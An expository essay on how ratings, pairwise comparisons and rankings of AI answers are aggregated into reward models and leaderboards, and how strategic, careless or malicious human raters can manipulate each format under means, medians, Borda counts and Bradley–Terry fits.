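# Ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings as feedback formats: how easily strategic raters can manipulate each

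## How ratings, comparisons and rankings become a reward, and how a rater can misreport

Developers of AI systems collect human judgments of the systems' answers. A judgment may be a score on a fixed scale, a choice between two answers, or a ranking of several. Software combines many judgments into one number for each answer or system, and that number either guides further training or determines a place on a public leaderboard. Papers use the terms raters, annotators, labelers and voters interchangeably for the people who judge.

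Some raters want to influence the combined result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who systematically misreport their preferences so that a language model repeats narratives they favour. The motive can also be financial, since an employee may want their company's model to top a leaderboard. How these raters can misreport depends on the feedback format. They can exaggerate a rating, choose the answer they think is worse in a pairwise comparison, or move a rival down in a ranking.

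### From judgments to a reward model or a leaderboard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. First, a pretrained language model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the one they prefer, or score or rank the answers. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a second neural network, which assigns each answer a single number. They adjust its weights so that these numbers make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

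A rater therefore influences the language model only through the reward model, which also scores answers that nobody has judged, so a false report about one prompt can affect how the chatbot replies to another. Fitting the reward model also assumes that one true reward function underlies all raters' judgments and that any departure from it is noise. When raters really do disagree, the fitting still combines their preferences in some way, and Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of preference aggregation.

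Leaderboards don't use a reward model. The best known is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site counts only votes cast before it shows the models' names, and it turns them into scores with a statistical method called Bradley–Terry. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. The top scores are close together. In the ranking for the week of October 12, 2026, published in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, 31 points separated first place from tenth. On the usual Elo scale, which chess uses, a 31-point gap means the leader would win about 54 of every 100 votes against the model in tenth place.

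### The formats, and which of them people use

In a rating, the rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers. In a ranking, the rater orders three or more answers from best to worst. Ratings are cardinal, meaning they show how much better one answer is than another, while plain comparisons and rankings are ordinal and show only the order. A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, so moving one answer can reverse several of them at once.

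These formats overlap in practice. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, shows an eight-point comparison scale from Anthropic's early Claude models, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no tie. A five-point version has a tie in the middle. Graded comparisons like these have a scale with endpoints, as do plain scores for a single answer. The field calls both Likert, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

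Other interfaces include a thumbs up or down, a choice among several generated images, and free text. Conitzer and colleagues want a format to be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable for training, and they note that free text may meet only the first two conditions. Lambert reports that almost all developers train on pairwise data, reduced to a chosen answer and a rejected one, and keep ratings as supplementary data. New leaderboards also use pairwise comparisons. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents the data company Scale's leaderboard for voice models, which records each vote as 0, 0.5 for a tie, or 1, and uses the votes to compute Elo scores.

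Ratings and comparisons gave similar results in one study that collected both on the same material. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, had annotators score each of two answers on a five-point scale, then compare them on a six-step scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, with no option for a tie. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90. Ratings were coarser: among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a preference in the comparison. The paper also tested reward models trained on each kind of data on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The best model trained only on ratings reached 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. These annotators had no obvious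 stake in the result, so the finding covers only honest use. But with accuracy that close, a designer can choose a format on other grounds, including incentives.

### Four combining rules

A combining rule is the procedure that turns all the raters' reports into one score, order or choice. The feedback format limits which rules a designer can use but does not determine the rule. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters who rank three alternatives. On the same ballots, a Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the alternative with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities, puts B first.

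The mean, the median and the Borda count are three of the four rules that matter most for ratings, comparisons and rankings of AI answers. The mean of an answer's ratings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is their sum divided by $n$, so changing any one rating by $\delta$ moves the mean by $\delta/n$. The median is the middle rating in sorted order, or the point halfway between the middle two when $n$ is even. A Borda count gives an answer one point for each answer below it in each rater's ranking, summed over raters. In the 23-voter case, C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20.

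The Bradley–Terry fit needs more explanation. It assigns each answer (or, on a leaderboard, each model) a hidden score $\theta$, and it supposes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. To find the scores, take the $N$ recorded comparisons, write $y_n = 1$ if the first of the two answers won comparison $n$ and $y_n = 0$ if it lost, and let $p_n$ be the probability of that first answer winning under the formula above. The log-likelihood of the data is then

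$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, y_n \log p_n + (1 - y_n)\log(1 - p_n) \,\big]$$

and the fit chooses the scores that make it as large as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, fix one model's score at zero. RLHF uses the same formula, except that the scores are outputs of the reward model.

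What the fit does to a crowd of disagreeing raters is easier to see from the condition that holds at the maximum. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $\theta_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{n \,\ni\, i} (\text{1 if } i \text{ won comparison } n,\ \text{else } 0) \;=\; \sum_{n \,\ni\, i} P(i \text{ wins comparison } n)$$

where both sums run over the comparisons that involve $i$. Each answer's actual wins must equal its predicted wins. Now suppose that every pair meets equally often. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same field, hence more actual wins, and so the order by score is simply the order by wins. That is a Borda count.

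*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general form of the result. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite. Under those conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit over pooled raters ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count would. Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward people for misreporting, and the paper concludes that annotators may have a reason to misreport too, even if they only compare two answers at a time. A live leaderboard meets these conditions only roughly, because new and leading models appear in more battles than others. Arena reweights the votes in its regression to correct for this.

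In practice, pipelines often combine aggregation rules. Wang and colleagues gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators, kept the three reports closest to each other, and rounded their mean. They dropped the pair if those three reports differed by more than two steps. This method discards a lone outlier when four or five people have answered. With only three, no report is discarded as an outlier, so a rater who wants the pair removed from the dataset can do this by answering at the far end of the scale.

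### Strategic, careless and destructive raters

A strategic rater reports whatever brings the combined result closest to what they want, whether or not it is true. For example, Conitzer and colleagues describe a voter whose favourite has no chance under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, and who therefore votes for somebody else. A strategic rater still reports honestly when that serves them best.

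Kleine Buening and colleagues model this formally for RLHF. Each labeler $i$ has their own reward function and judges the final chatbot by the average reward its answers earn under that function. Truthful labelers choose between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their real reward function, while labelers who misreport choose as though they had a different one. Labelers care about the reward model only because it affects the final chatbot.

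Careless raters aren't trying to produce any particular result, but their errors can still change a ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) calls them apathetic, meaning that they come for free access to a chatbot and click at random. In the paper's experiment, replacing 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones moved Llama-2-13b-chat up five places and Mistral-7b-instruct down five.

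A vandal deliberately tries to spoil the result and does not care which answer benefits. Work on adversarial corruption of RLHF data fits this case, since researchers there assume that someone has tampered with a fixed share of the samples and look for training methods that still work, whatever the motive. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their own problem from this work for that reason. Papers do not use these terms consistently, however. The "adversarial" voter in Zhao and colleagues is a developer who votes up their own model, and who counts as a strategic rater because they have a preferred result.

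Strategic, malicious and careless raters need different remedies. A strategic rater will report honestly if the designer makes honesty the best strategy, but this won't change the behaviour of a vandal, or of a careless rater who isn't weighing outcomes at all. It is hard to tell them apart from their reports, because a report that differs from the others may be a lie, a mistake or a sincere opinion. Honest raters can disagree widely. When Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates judge essay-like answers with clear guidelines and unlimited time, agreement between them ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

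### Strategyproofness and manipulability

A combining rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Write $f$ for the rule, $t_i$ for rater $i$'s true report, $r_i$ for any other report they might send, $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, and $u_i$ for how much rater $i$ likes a result. The rule is strategyproof when

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

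for every rater, every false report and every possible set of reports from the others. The last clause is what makes the property strong. Under a strategyproof rule a rater has no need to guess what the others will say, because no answer to that question would make a lie worthwhile.

For RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues state the strategyproofness condition in expectation, since the labelers' choices are partly random. They compare a labeler who draws answers from their true probabilities with one who draws from false ones. They leave out the labeler who draws an honest answer, sees that it came out wrong and flips it, because that person may only be correcting noise. They also define a weaker property, $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, under which a labeler may gain by misreporting, but never by more than $\varepsilon$.

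Strategyproofness is a yes-or-no property. The authors show that two existing RLHF methods lack it, and a bare "no" does not help anyone choose between formats. For that one needs degrees, and manipulability has three that are worth measuring separately:

- How often a gain is possible: the share of situations, meaning sets of honest opinions among the raters, in which somebody could do better by misreporting.
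- How many reports it takes: the smallest number of false reports that changes the result. In a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three well-chosen votes put a different model on top. Their search had the whole table of votes in view, which no voter has.
- How far the result moves: the shift in a score that a given number of false reports can cause. With ten raters, a scale from 1 to 7 and a mean, one person can move an answer's score by at most 0.6.

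How often raters can gain by misreporting doesn't determine how far they can move the score. One rule might let a rater gain in only one situation out of a thousand, but let that rater move the score across half the scale. Another might let nearly every rater gain a little, nearly always. Which is worse depends on what the score is for. A leaderboard with 31 points between first and tenth is sensitive to small shifts, while a reward model that only has to separate good answers from terrible ones can tolerate a fair amount of manipulation.

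### Ten raters and three answers

To compare the formats, suppose ten raters score three answers to one prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. A and B are both good, while C is a filler, a weak answer that cannot win. Six raters give A 5, B 6 and C 2. The other four give A 6, B 5 and C 2.

Each person's ratings imply a ranking and a full set of pairwise choices, so we can apply all four rules to the same honest opinions. The six raters rank B first, A second and C third, while the four rank A first, B second and C third. B therefore beats A by six votes to four, and A and B each beat C by ten to none.

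| Combining rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Median rating | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Borda count | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry score, with A fixed at 0 | 0 | 0.41 | no finite value |

The Bradley–Terry lead of 0.41 is the logarithm of 6/4. C never wins, so the likelihood keeps rising as its score falls, and C has no finite score unless the fit includes a penalty like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues add. B wins under every rule when all raters are honest.

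The four raters want A to win. Whether they can make that happen by misreporting depends on the rule. Marking B down works under a mean but not under a median, and ranking B below the filler works under a Borda count.

People disagree about which format is safest against raters like these four. Some hold that pairwise comparisons are safer than ratings because a rater who only picks between two options has no scale on which to exaggerate. Others hold that ratings are safer, provided they are combined by taking the median. Still others hold that the combining rule matters more than the format.

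## The view that comparisons are safer because they leave no scale to exaggerate on

In the earlier example of ten raters and three answers, six raters prefer B and four prefer A, each by a single point, and B wins on mean rating by 5.6 to 5.4. If one of the four, who honestly rates A 6 and B 5, instead reports 7 for A and 1 for B, A's total rises from 54 to 55 and B's falls from 56 to 52. A then wins by 5.5 to 5.2.

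One rater in ten has reversed the result by exaggerating how much better one answer is, without lying about which is better. A milder exaggeration would also have worked. Scores of 7 for A and 3 for B give means of 5.5 and 5.4, and those scores look like a slightly harsh rater's. A plain choice between A and B gives raters no way to exaggerate the margin.

### How far one rater can move a mean

Let the scale run from $L$ to $U$, with width $w = U - L$, and let $n$ people rate an answer. If one of them honestly thinks the answer deserves $t$ but reports $r$, the mean shifts by

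$$\frac{r - t}{n}, \qquad \text{and since both } r \text{ and } t \text{ lie between } L \text{ and } U, \qquad \left|\frac{r-t}{n}\right| \le \frac{w}{n}.$$

The shift grows steadily as $r$ moves away from $t$, so a rater who wants the mean as high as possible reports $U$, and one who wants it as low as possible reports $L$. With ten raters on a 1 to 7 scale, this gives the limit of 0.6, which a rater can reach only if their honest score is at the opposite end of the scale from the one they report. The rater whose honest score for B was 5 could lower B's mean by 0.4.

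The gap between the two means decides the winner. A rater who honestly puts A above B by $d$ points adds $d/n$ to A's lead, and the most anyone can add is $w/n$, by reporting the two endpoints. Exaggerating can therefore add up to $(w-d)/n$. In the example that is $(6-1)/10 = 0.5$, more than twice B's honest lead of 0.2. A rater who sincerely thinks A is a 7 and B is a 1 gains nothing by exaggerating. Raters who barely prefer A can gain the most, almost $w/n$, although they also have the least reason to exaggerate.

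With a thousand raters, the limit on that scale falls to 0.006. But annotation projects rarely have a thousand people judge one answer. With three raters, the fewest *HelpSteer2-Preference* used for a pair, one rater could move a plain mean on a five-point scale by up to 1.33 points.

### When everybody exaggerates

Raters who don't care which answer wins and only want the mean to land near their own honest score also have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the case of an evaluator on a 0 to 10 scale who thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. An honest 3 produces a mean of 5, while a 0 produces a mean of 4, which is closer to 3. If there are $n$ raters, this rater's honest score is $t$, and the other reports add up to $S$, their best report is $nt - S$, or the nearest endpoint if that is off the scale. Here it is $9 - 12 = -3$, so they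 report 0.

The same thing happens when voters split a budget. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), which examines how a blockchain project distributes grants, gives an example with two voters and two recipients. One voter wants a 75/25 split and the other wants 0/100, so the mean is 37.5/62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100/0, the mean becomes 50/50, which is closer to the split that voter actually wants.

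*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if every rater behaves this way. When the reports are averaged, there is always at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If the raters all want different results, then in every equilibrium all but at most one of them report an endpoint of the scale. If one rater reports something else, that rater gets exactly the mean they wanted.

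Five raters on the 1 to 7 scale who honestly think an answer deserves 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 end up reporting 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7, which lowers the mean from 5 to 4.6. Li and colleagues point out that the raters can reach these reports without knowing each other's real opinions, if they take turns and each gives their own best response to the latest reports.

If all ten raters in the main example want their favourite to win and use the whole scale, the four report A 7 and B 1, and the six report A 1 and B 7. The means are 3.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so B wins again, matching the six-to-four split. With only two answers, universal exaggeration turns a mean into a majority vote. With more answers, it turns the mean into approval voting, where people mark each option as acceptable or not. The problem arises when only some raters exaggerate, because the honest ones lose influence without knowing it. A comparison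 avoids this by giving everyone a full vote from the start.

Designers often know this but still use the mean. According to Li and colleagues, some want the estimate with the smallest squared error, some think outliers should influence the result, and some find the alternatives hard to explain to the public. The mean is still the usual way to combine paper reviews and student evaluations of teaching.

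### Why a single comparison is immune

If the same ten people say only whether A or B is better, and the majority decides, B wins six to four. The four who prefer A can't change the result by misreporting, since voting for B would only widen B's lead. Each vote adds either $+1$ or $-1$ to A's lead, so someone who slightly prefers A already adds the full $+1$ by voting honestly and gains nothing by exaggerating.

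Majority voting between two options is strategyproof for any number of voters. Suppose a voter prefers A, and the others have cast $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B. An honest vote makes the count $a+1$ to $b$, and a false one makes it $a$ to $b+1$. If A wins after the false vote, then $a > b+1$, so A would also have won after an honest vote. A false vote therefore never helps the voter, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

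*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the stronger result that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always names one winner. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) proves that a rule is also strategyproof if an option needs support above some threshold higher than one half to win, and both options remain possible winners when neither passes it.

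This protection is unfair to raters who honestly feel strongly. Suppose the four really did think A was a 7 and B a 1. The means would then be 5.8 for A and 4.0 for B, and A arguably ought to win, since the six barely care. B would still win the vote six to four. A designer looking at a 7 and a 1 cannot tell a strong opinion from an inflated one, and a majority vote avoids the problem by ignoring strength altogether.

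It also matters that the choice is binary. On the eight-point comparison scale from Anthropic's early work, a rater can say that A is much better than B. If the designer averages those answers, strategic raters should pick the ends of the scale, as they would with averaged ratings. The usual reduction to a chosen and a rejected answer, which Lambert also describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removes the incentive to exaggerate, whether or not anyone intended that. A tie button leaves a little room for exaggeration, because a rater who honestly thinks two answers are about equal can vote for the one they like marginally more.

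### Who prefers comparisons, and for what reasons

Most of the people who chose comparisons for training AI systems were not thinking about exaggeration. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is the source of the method that later RLHF work built on. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and said which clip was better. The main reason the paper gives for using comparisons is that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

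That was the researchers' experience, not the result of a controlled test. They did compare training on the two kinds of data, but a program supplied the true reward in place of human scores. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari. The paper also assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which describes a careless rater, not a strategic one.

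*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) randomly assigned people to either score items or compare them, then converted the scores into comparisons. The converted scores typically had more errors than the direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that people don't make the same kind of random error in both tasks, so scores aren't necessarily as accurate as comparisons, even though they can be sorted into an order.

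A separate argument for comparisons is that raters calibrate differently. One person's 5 is another person's 7, but a comparison only requires each rater to be consistent with themselves. This is a good argument, though people tend to overstate it. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) allows raters to distort their scores in arbitrary ways and still finds methods that use the scores and beat every method that uses only the order. The result is meant for careful work such as peer review. Many annotation jobs are closer to quick paid tasks, for which the paper acknowledges that an order is often easier and faster to give.

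The calibration argument covers part of the strategic problem. A rater who stretches the scale but keeps the order right, like the one who gave A 7 and B 1, looks the same as a rater with an odd personal scale, and a comparison removes both distortions. But a comparison does not correct a false order, which no difference in calibration would produce.

Lambert's reasons are practical too. He says that judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one, but this is a reason to collect ratings as much as comparisons. He also warns collectors about problems such as raters who react mostly to an answer's opening words, like being flattered or favour long answers, which are biases of sincere people.

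The strategic argument for ordinal reports appears more often in work on peer assessment, where people grade their own competitors and have an obvious motive to lie. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, consider reviewers whose own work is in the competition. If a mean score decides the final order, these reviewers do best by giving everyone else the lowest possible score, however good their own submission is. The paper then examines rankings, in a setup where five reviewers each ranked three of five submissions, a Borda count combined the lists, and one reviewer was free to lie. No fixed way of reordering the list did better than honest ranking for every position the liar's own work might hold.

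This supports ordinal reports up to a point. Reviewers who rank need to know where their own work stands to benefit from lying, while those who give scores don't need to know anything. But lying may still benefit a reviewer who does know, and the setting is a ranking of three items under a Borda count, which is very different from a vote between two. Dery, in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, also gives strategic behaviour as a reason for her design, which adds pairwise questions to students' ratings of class presentations. But her system uses the median rating first and the rankings from the pairwise questions only to break ties, so it is hard to credit the comparisons with any protection it has.

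### Each pair on its own

The proof for two options assumes that the majority decides one pair and that nobody uses the votes for anything else. Some real decisions meet both conditions. If a developer shows users two versions of a chatbot, releases the one with more votes and then discards the votes, the procedure is strategyproof, at least for users who care only about that release.

Usually, though, people want an order or a score for many answers, and separate majority verdicts may be inconsistent with each other. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Each verdict is safe from manipulation, but together they don't determine a best answer. Breaking the cycle requires another rule, and raters can then try to influence its result.

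Manipulation can start without a circle of majority preferences. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that combine voters' rankings into one overall ranking. Its only requirement is that when the pairwise majorities form a consistent order, the rule must return it. With four or more options and at least nine voters (the theorem leaves out 10, 12, 14 and 16), no such rule is strategyproof. Following the majority is safe from manipulation when there is only one pair, but with enough pairs some voters can gain by lying.

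Reward fitting departs further from the isolated vote because it fits one function to all the comparisons instead of deciding each pair. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) notes that in a language model, the reward model also has to spread what it has learned from whole answers over every individual token, or word fragment. Because all the comparisons are fitted together, a vote between B and C changes B's score, and with it B's standing against A. The four raters who could do nothing about the A–B vote can now lower B's score by choosing the filler in the B–C vote.

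For this reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues test for strategyproofness in the finished chatbot rather than in single answers. A rater who wants A to win still has no reason to lie when comparing A and B, but may have a reason to lie about every other pair that includes B.

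## The view that ratings are safer when combined by a median

The evaluator who thought a response deserved a 3 but reported 0 to offset two expected 6s lowered the mean from 5 to 4. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the same lie does not change the median, which is 6 whether the evaluator reports 3 or 0. Raters can exaggerate on a rating scale, but whether this changes the result depends on how the ratings are combined.

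People who favour ratings keep the scale, which shows how good each answer is as well as which is better, but replace the mean with the median so that raters gain nothing by exaggerating. They also like that when each answer gets its own median, ratings of C can't affect the scores of A or B, whereas in a Bradley–Terry fit a vote between B and C can change B's standing against A.

### Why a median gives no reason to lie

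The economist Hervé Moulin published the classic result in 1980. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, give a short proof for reviewers who score papers. Suppose a rater honestly thinks an answer deserves $t$ and wants the combined score to land as close to $t$ as possible. Let $m$ be the median when this rater reports $t$. There are three cases:

- If $t < m$, any other report at or below $m$ leaves the median at $m$, because the same number of reports still lie on each side. A report above $m$ either leaves the median alone or raises it, which takes it further from $t$.
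- If $t > m$, the same argument works in reverse. Reports at or above $m$ change nothing, and a report below $m$ can only push the median down, away from $t$.
- If $t = m$, the rater already has exactly the score they want.

When ratings are combined by a median, a rater does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, whatever the other raters report. A rater whose honest rating is below the median cannot lower the median by reporting a lower one, because the median depends on how many ratings lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

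With an even number of raters, the proof fails if the median is taken as the point halfway between the two middle scores. Suppose ten people give five 4s, one 6 and four 7s. The halfway median is 5. If the person who gave 6 reports 7 instead, the middle scores become 4 and 7 and the median rises to 5.5, which is closer to 6. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle scores, which here is 4 whether or not the rater lies. A designer who wants the guarantee has to check which median the software computes, because standard software usually returns the halfway value.

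In the example with ten raters and three answers, the medians are 5 for A and 6 for B under either convention. The four raters who prefer A give it 6, already above its median, and give B 5, already below its median. If all four report 7 for A and 1 for B, the medians stay at 5 and 6, and no other reports from them would change this, because the other six raters all give A 5 and B 6. Under a mean, one exaggerating rater was enough to make A win, but under a median the four would need a fifth rater to mark B down with them.

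The proof covers raters who want each item's median score to be close to their own score for it. A rater who only wants A to win, and whose honest score for B is above B's median, can sometimes lower that median by marking B down.

### Medians inside a fitted model

A reward model makes this harder, because developers fit one function to all the ratings. The loss, the measure of error that fitting minimises, then acts as the combining rule. If several people rate the same answer and the model can give that answer any score, minimising squared error produces the mean of their ratings, while minimising absolute error produces the median.

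Noothigattu and colleagues studied this choice for peer review. They wanted to learn one function that turns a paper's scores on criteria such as novelty and technical quality into an overall recommendation. Their family of losses has two settings. The first, $p$, controls how one reviewer's errors across papers add up, and the second, $q$, controls how the reviewers' totals add up. They set three conditions:

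- If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function must return it.
- If one paper's recommendations, sorted in order, are all at least as high as another's, its result must be at least as high too.
- No reviewer can bring the results closer to their own recommendations by misreporting.

Only $p = q = 1$, which is absolute error, meets all three. With any $q$ above 1, a reviewer can gain by lying. In the paper's example, two reviewers give a submission 1 and 0, and the fitted score is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead, the fitted score becomes 1, which is the score that reviewer wanted.

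Applying absolute error to 9,197 reviews from a 2017 AI conference produced a list of top papers that overlapped by 79.2% with the papers the conference accepted, so about a fifth of the accepted list would have changed. The theorem assumes that every reviewer scores every paper and that all reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Annotators usually see only a small share of the answers, so a developer who switches a reward model to absolute error gets better incentives but not the full guarantee.

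### Other reasons to prefer a median

The median also suits rating scales because it requires only an order from worst to best, so it works even for grades like A, B and C. A mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and raters may not use the numbers that way.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add a democratic argument for the median. With an odd number of raters, it is the only score that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. They illustrate the median with the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on a country fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

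They also prove that larger groups make a median more likely to be exactly right, provided that people judge independently and each person's chance of guessing too high is below one half, as is their chance of guessing too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, and raters who share blind spots would violate them. With weaker assumptions, larger groups still help, but the chance of a correct median may never approach certainty.

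### Majority judgment and the costs of a median

On a 1 to 7 scale, medians are whole numbers if the designer takes the lower middle score when the number of ratings is even, so many answers will tie. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed a voting method, majority judgment, that can break such ties. Each voter grades every candidate, and each candidate's result is the median grade, or the lower middle grade when the number of grades is even. To break a tie, the counters remove one copy of the median grade from each tied candidate and take the median again, repeating until the candidates differ. For example, an answer with ratings 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7 ties with one that has 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. After removing a 5 from each, the lower medians are 5 and 4, so the first answer wins.

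When candidates share the same median grade, a single vote can sharply change the result of the tie-break. Jennings (2010), in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, gives an example with 100 voters and five candidates tied on the median. With this many voters, the tie-break usually reduces to a score equal to the share of grades above the median if more grades lie above it than below, and minus the share below otherwise. One candidate has 41 grades above and 40 below, so it scores 0.41 and comes first. If one voter moves from above to below, the score becomes −0.41 and the candidate drops to last. Jennings proposes a smoother formula under which this change would not alter the order, but he acknowledges that it gives up some resistance to manipulation, because the standard score usually ignores small changes on one side.

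The median can also jump when one rater is added. Suppose five raters give an answer 2 and five give it 6, so the lower median is 2. If an eleventh rater gives 6, the median becomes 6, while the mean moves only from 4 to 4.18. This happens when opinions split into two camps of similar size, which seems likely for answers to political or moral questions.

A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. An answer rated 6 by six raters and 1 by four has the same median, 6, as an answer that all ten rate 6. If those four noticed a dangerous error, the median doesn't reflect it. Likewise, in the ten-rater example, if the four honestly thought A was a 7 and B a 1, the medians of A and B would still be 5 and 6, and B would win just as it does in a majority vote.

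One remedy is to use a position in the sorted list other than the median. Dietrich and List show that any fixed position, such as the third lowest of ten, also gives raters no opportunity to manipulate a single score. The third lowest of six 6s and four 1s is 1, so the four raters' warning would determine the result. But any three raters could then give any answer a low score, sincerely or not.

### The linear median

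Moulin considered rules that return the common score when all raters agree, treat raters alike, and never lower the result when someone raises a rating. Jennings explains that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the $n$ ratings together with $n-1$ fixed numbers that the designer chooses in advance. If half of the fixed numbers are at the bottom of the scale and half are at the top, the result is the ordinary median. If all of them are at the bottom, the result is the lowest rating.

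Jennings spaces the fixed numbers evenly and calls the result the linear median. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is the largest $x$ such that at least $x$ percent of raters gave $x$ or more. In symbols, with the ratings $a_1, \dots, a_n$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$M(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \max\left\{\, y \in [0,1] \;:\; \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge y\}}{n} \ge y \,\right\}.$$

If six out of ten raters give 100 and four give 0, the linear median and the mean are both 60, while the ordinary median is 100. The linear median equals the mean whenever every rater picks an endpoint of the scale.

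With the linear median, raters can report their honest scores and get the result that strategic exaggeration would have produced under a mean. The five raters with honest scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 moved the mean to 4.6 by exaggerating, and 4.6 is also the linear median of their honest scores. Jennings motivates the rule this way, as the equilibrium of a game in which voters can give only the lowest or highest score and each wants the average to match a personal target.

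The linear median also limits how far one rater can move the result. Changing one rating from the bottom of the scale to the top shifts the middle of the combined list by one place. Because the fixed numbers are evenly spaced, neighbours in that list are at most $1/n$ of the scale apart, so the result moves by at most $1/n$. No rule that returns the common score when raters agree can have a smaller limit. If all $n$ raters switch from the bottom to the top one at a time, the result crosses the whole scale in $n$ steps, so at least one step must be $1/n$ or more.

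The limit on how far one rater can move the result is the same for a mean as for a linear median, but the mean isn't strategyproof. Jennings proves that the linear median is the only strategyproof rule that achieves this limit. With ten raters on a 1 to 7 scale, the limit is 0.6 points, while one rater can move an ordinary median by up to 6. If the ratings are five 2s and five 6s, adding another 6 moves the linear median only from 4 to 4.27.

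This smaller influence doesn't make the linear median better in every situation. In the ten-rater example, A and B tie at 5 under the linear median. If all four A supporters report 1 for B, B's score falls to 4.6 and A wins, which the same four people could not achieve under an ordinary median. They would have no reason to do this if they wanted accurate scores, since they think B deserves exactly 5. The linear median also needs a scale with equal steps, so it loses the ordinary median's advantage with rough grades.

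### Strategic ratings and the true order

Advocates of range voting make a separate argument for ratings. In range voting, voters score every option and the highest total wins, which is the same as combining ratings with a mean, so voters have a reason to exaggerate. The advocates accept this but argue that exaggerated ratings still keep the options in the right order, at least when there are only three.

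Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, proves that with three options, a best strategic vote never has to score one option above another that you prefer. Giving your favourite the top score can change the winner only by making your favourite win, so it never hurts you. Giving your least favourite the bottom score is safe for the same reason. The remaining option's score can then tie with one of the others but can't fall on the wrong side of either. The proof requires only that an option's combined score depends on its own ratings and never falls when one of them rises, so it also works for a median.

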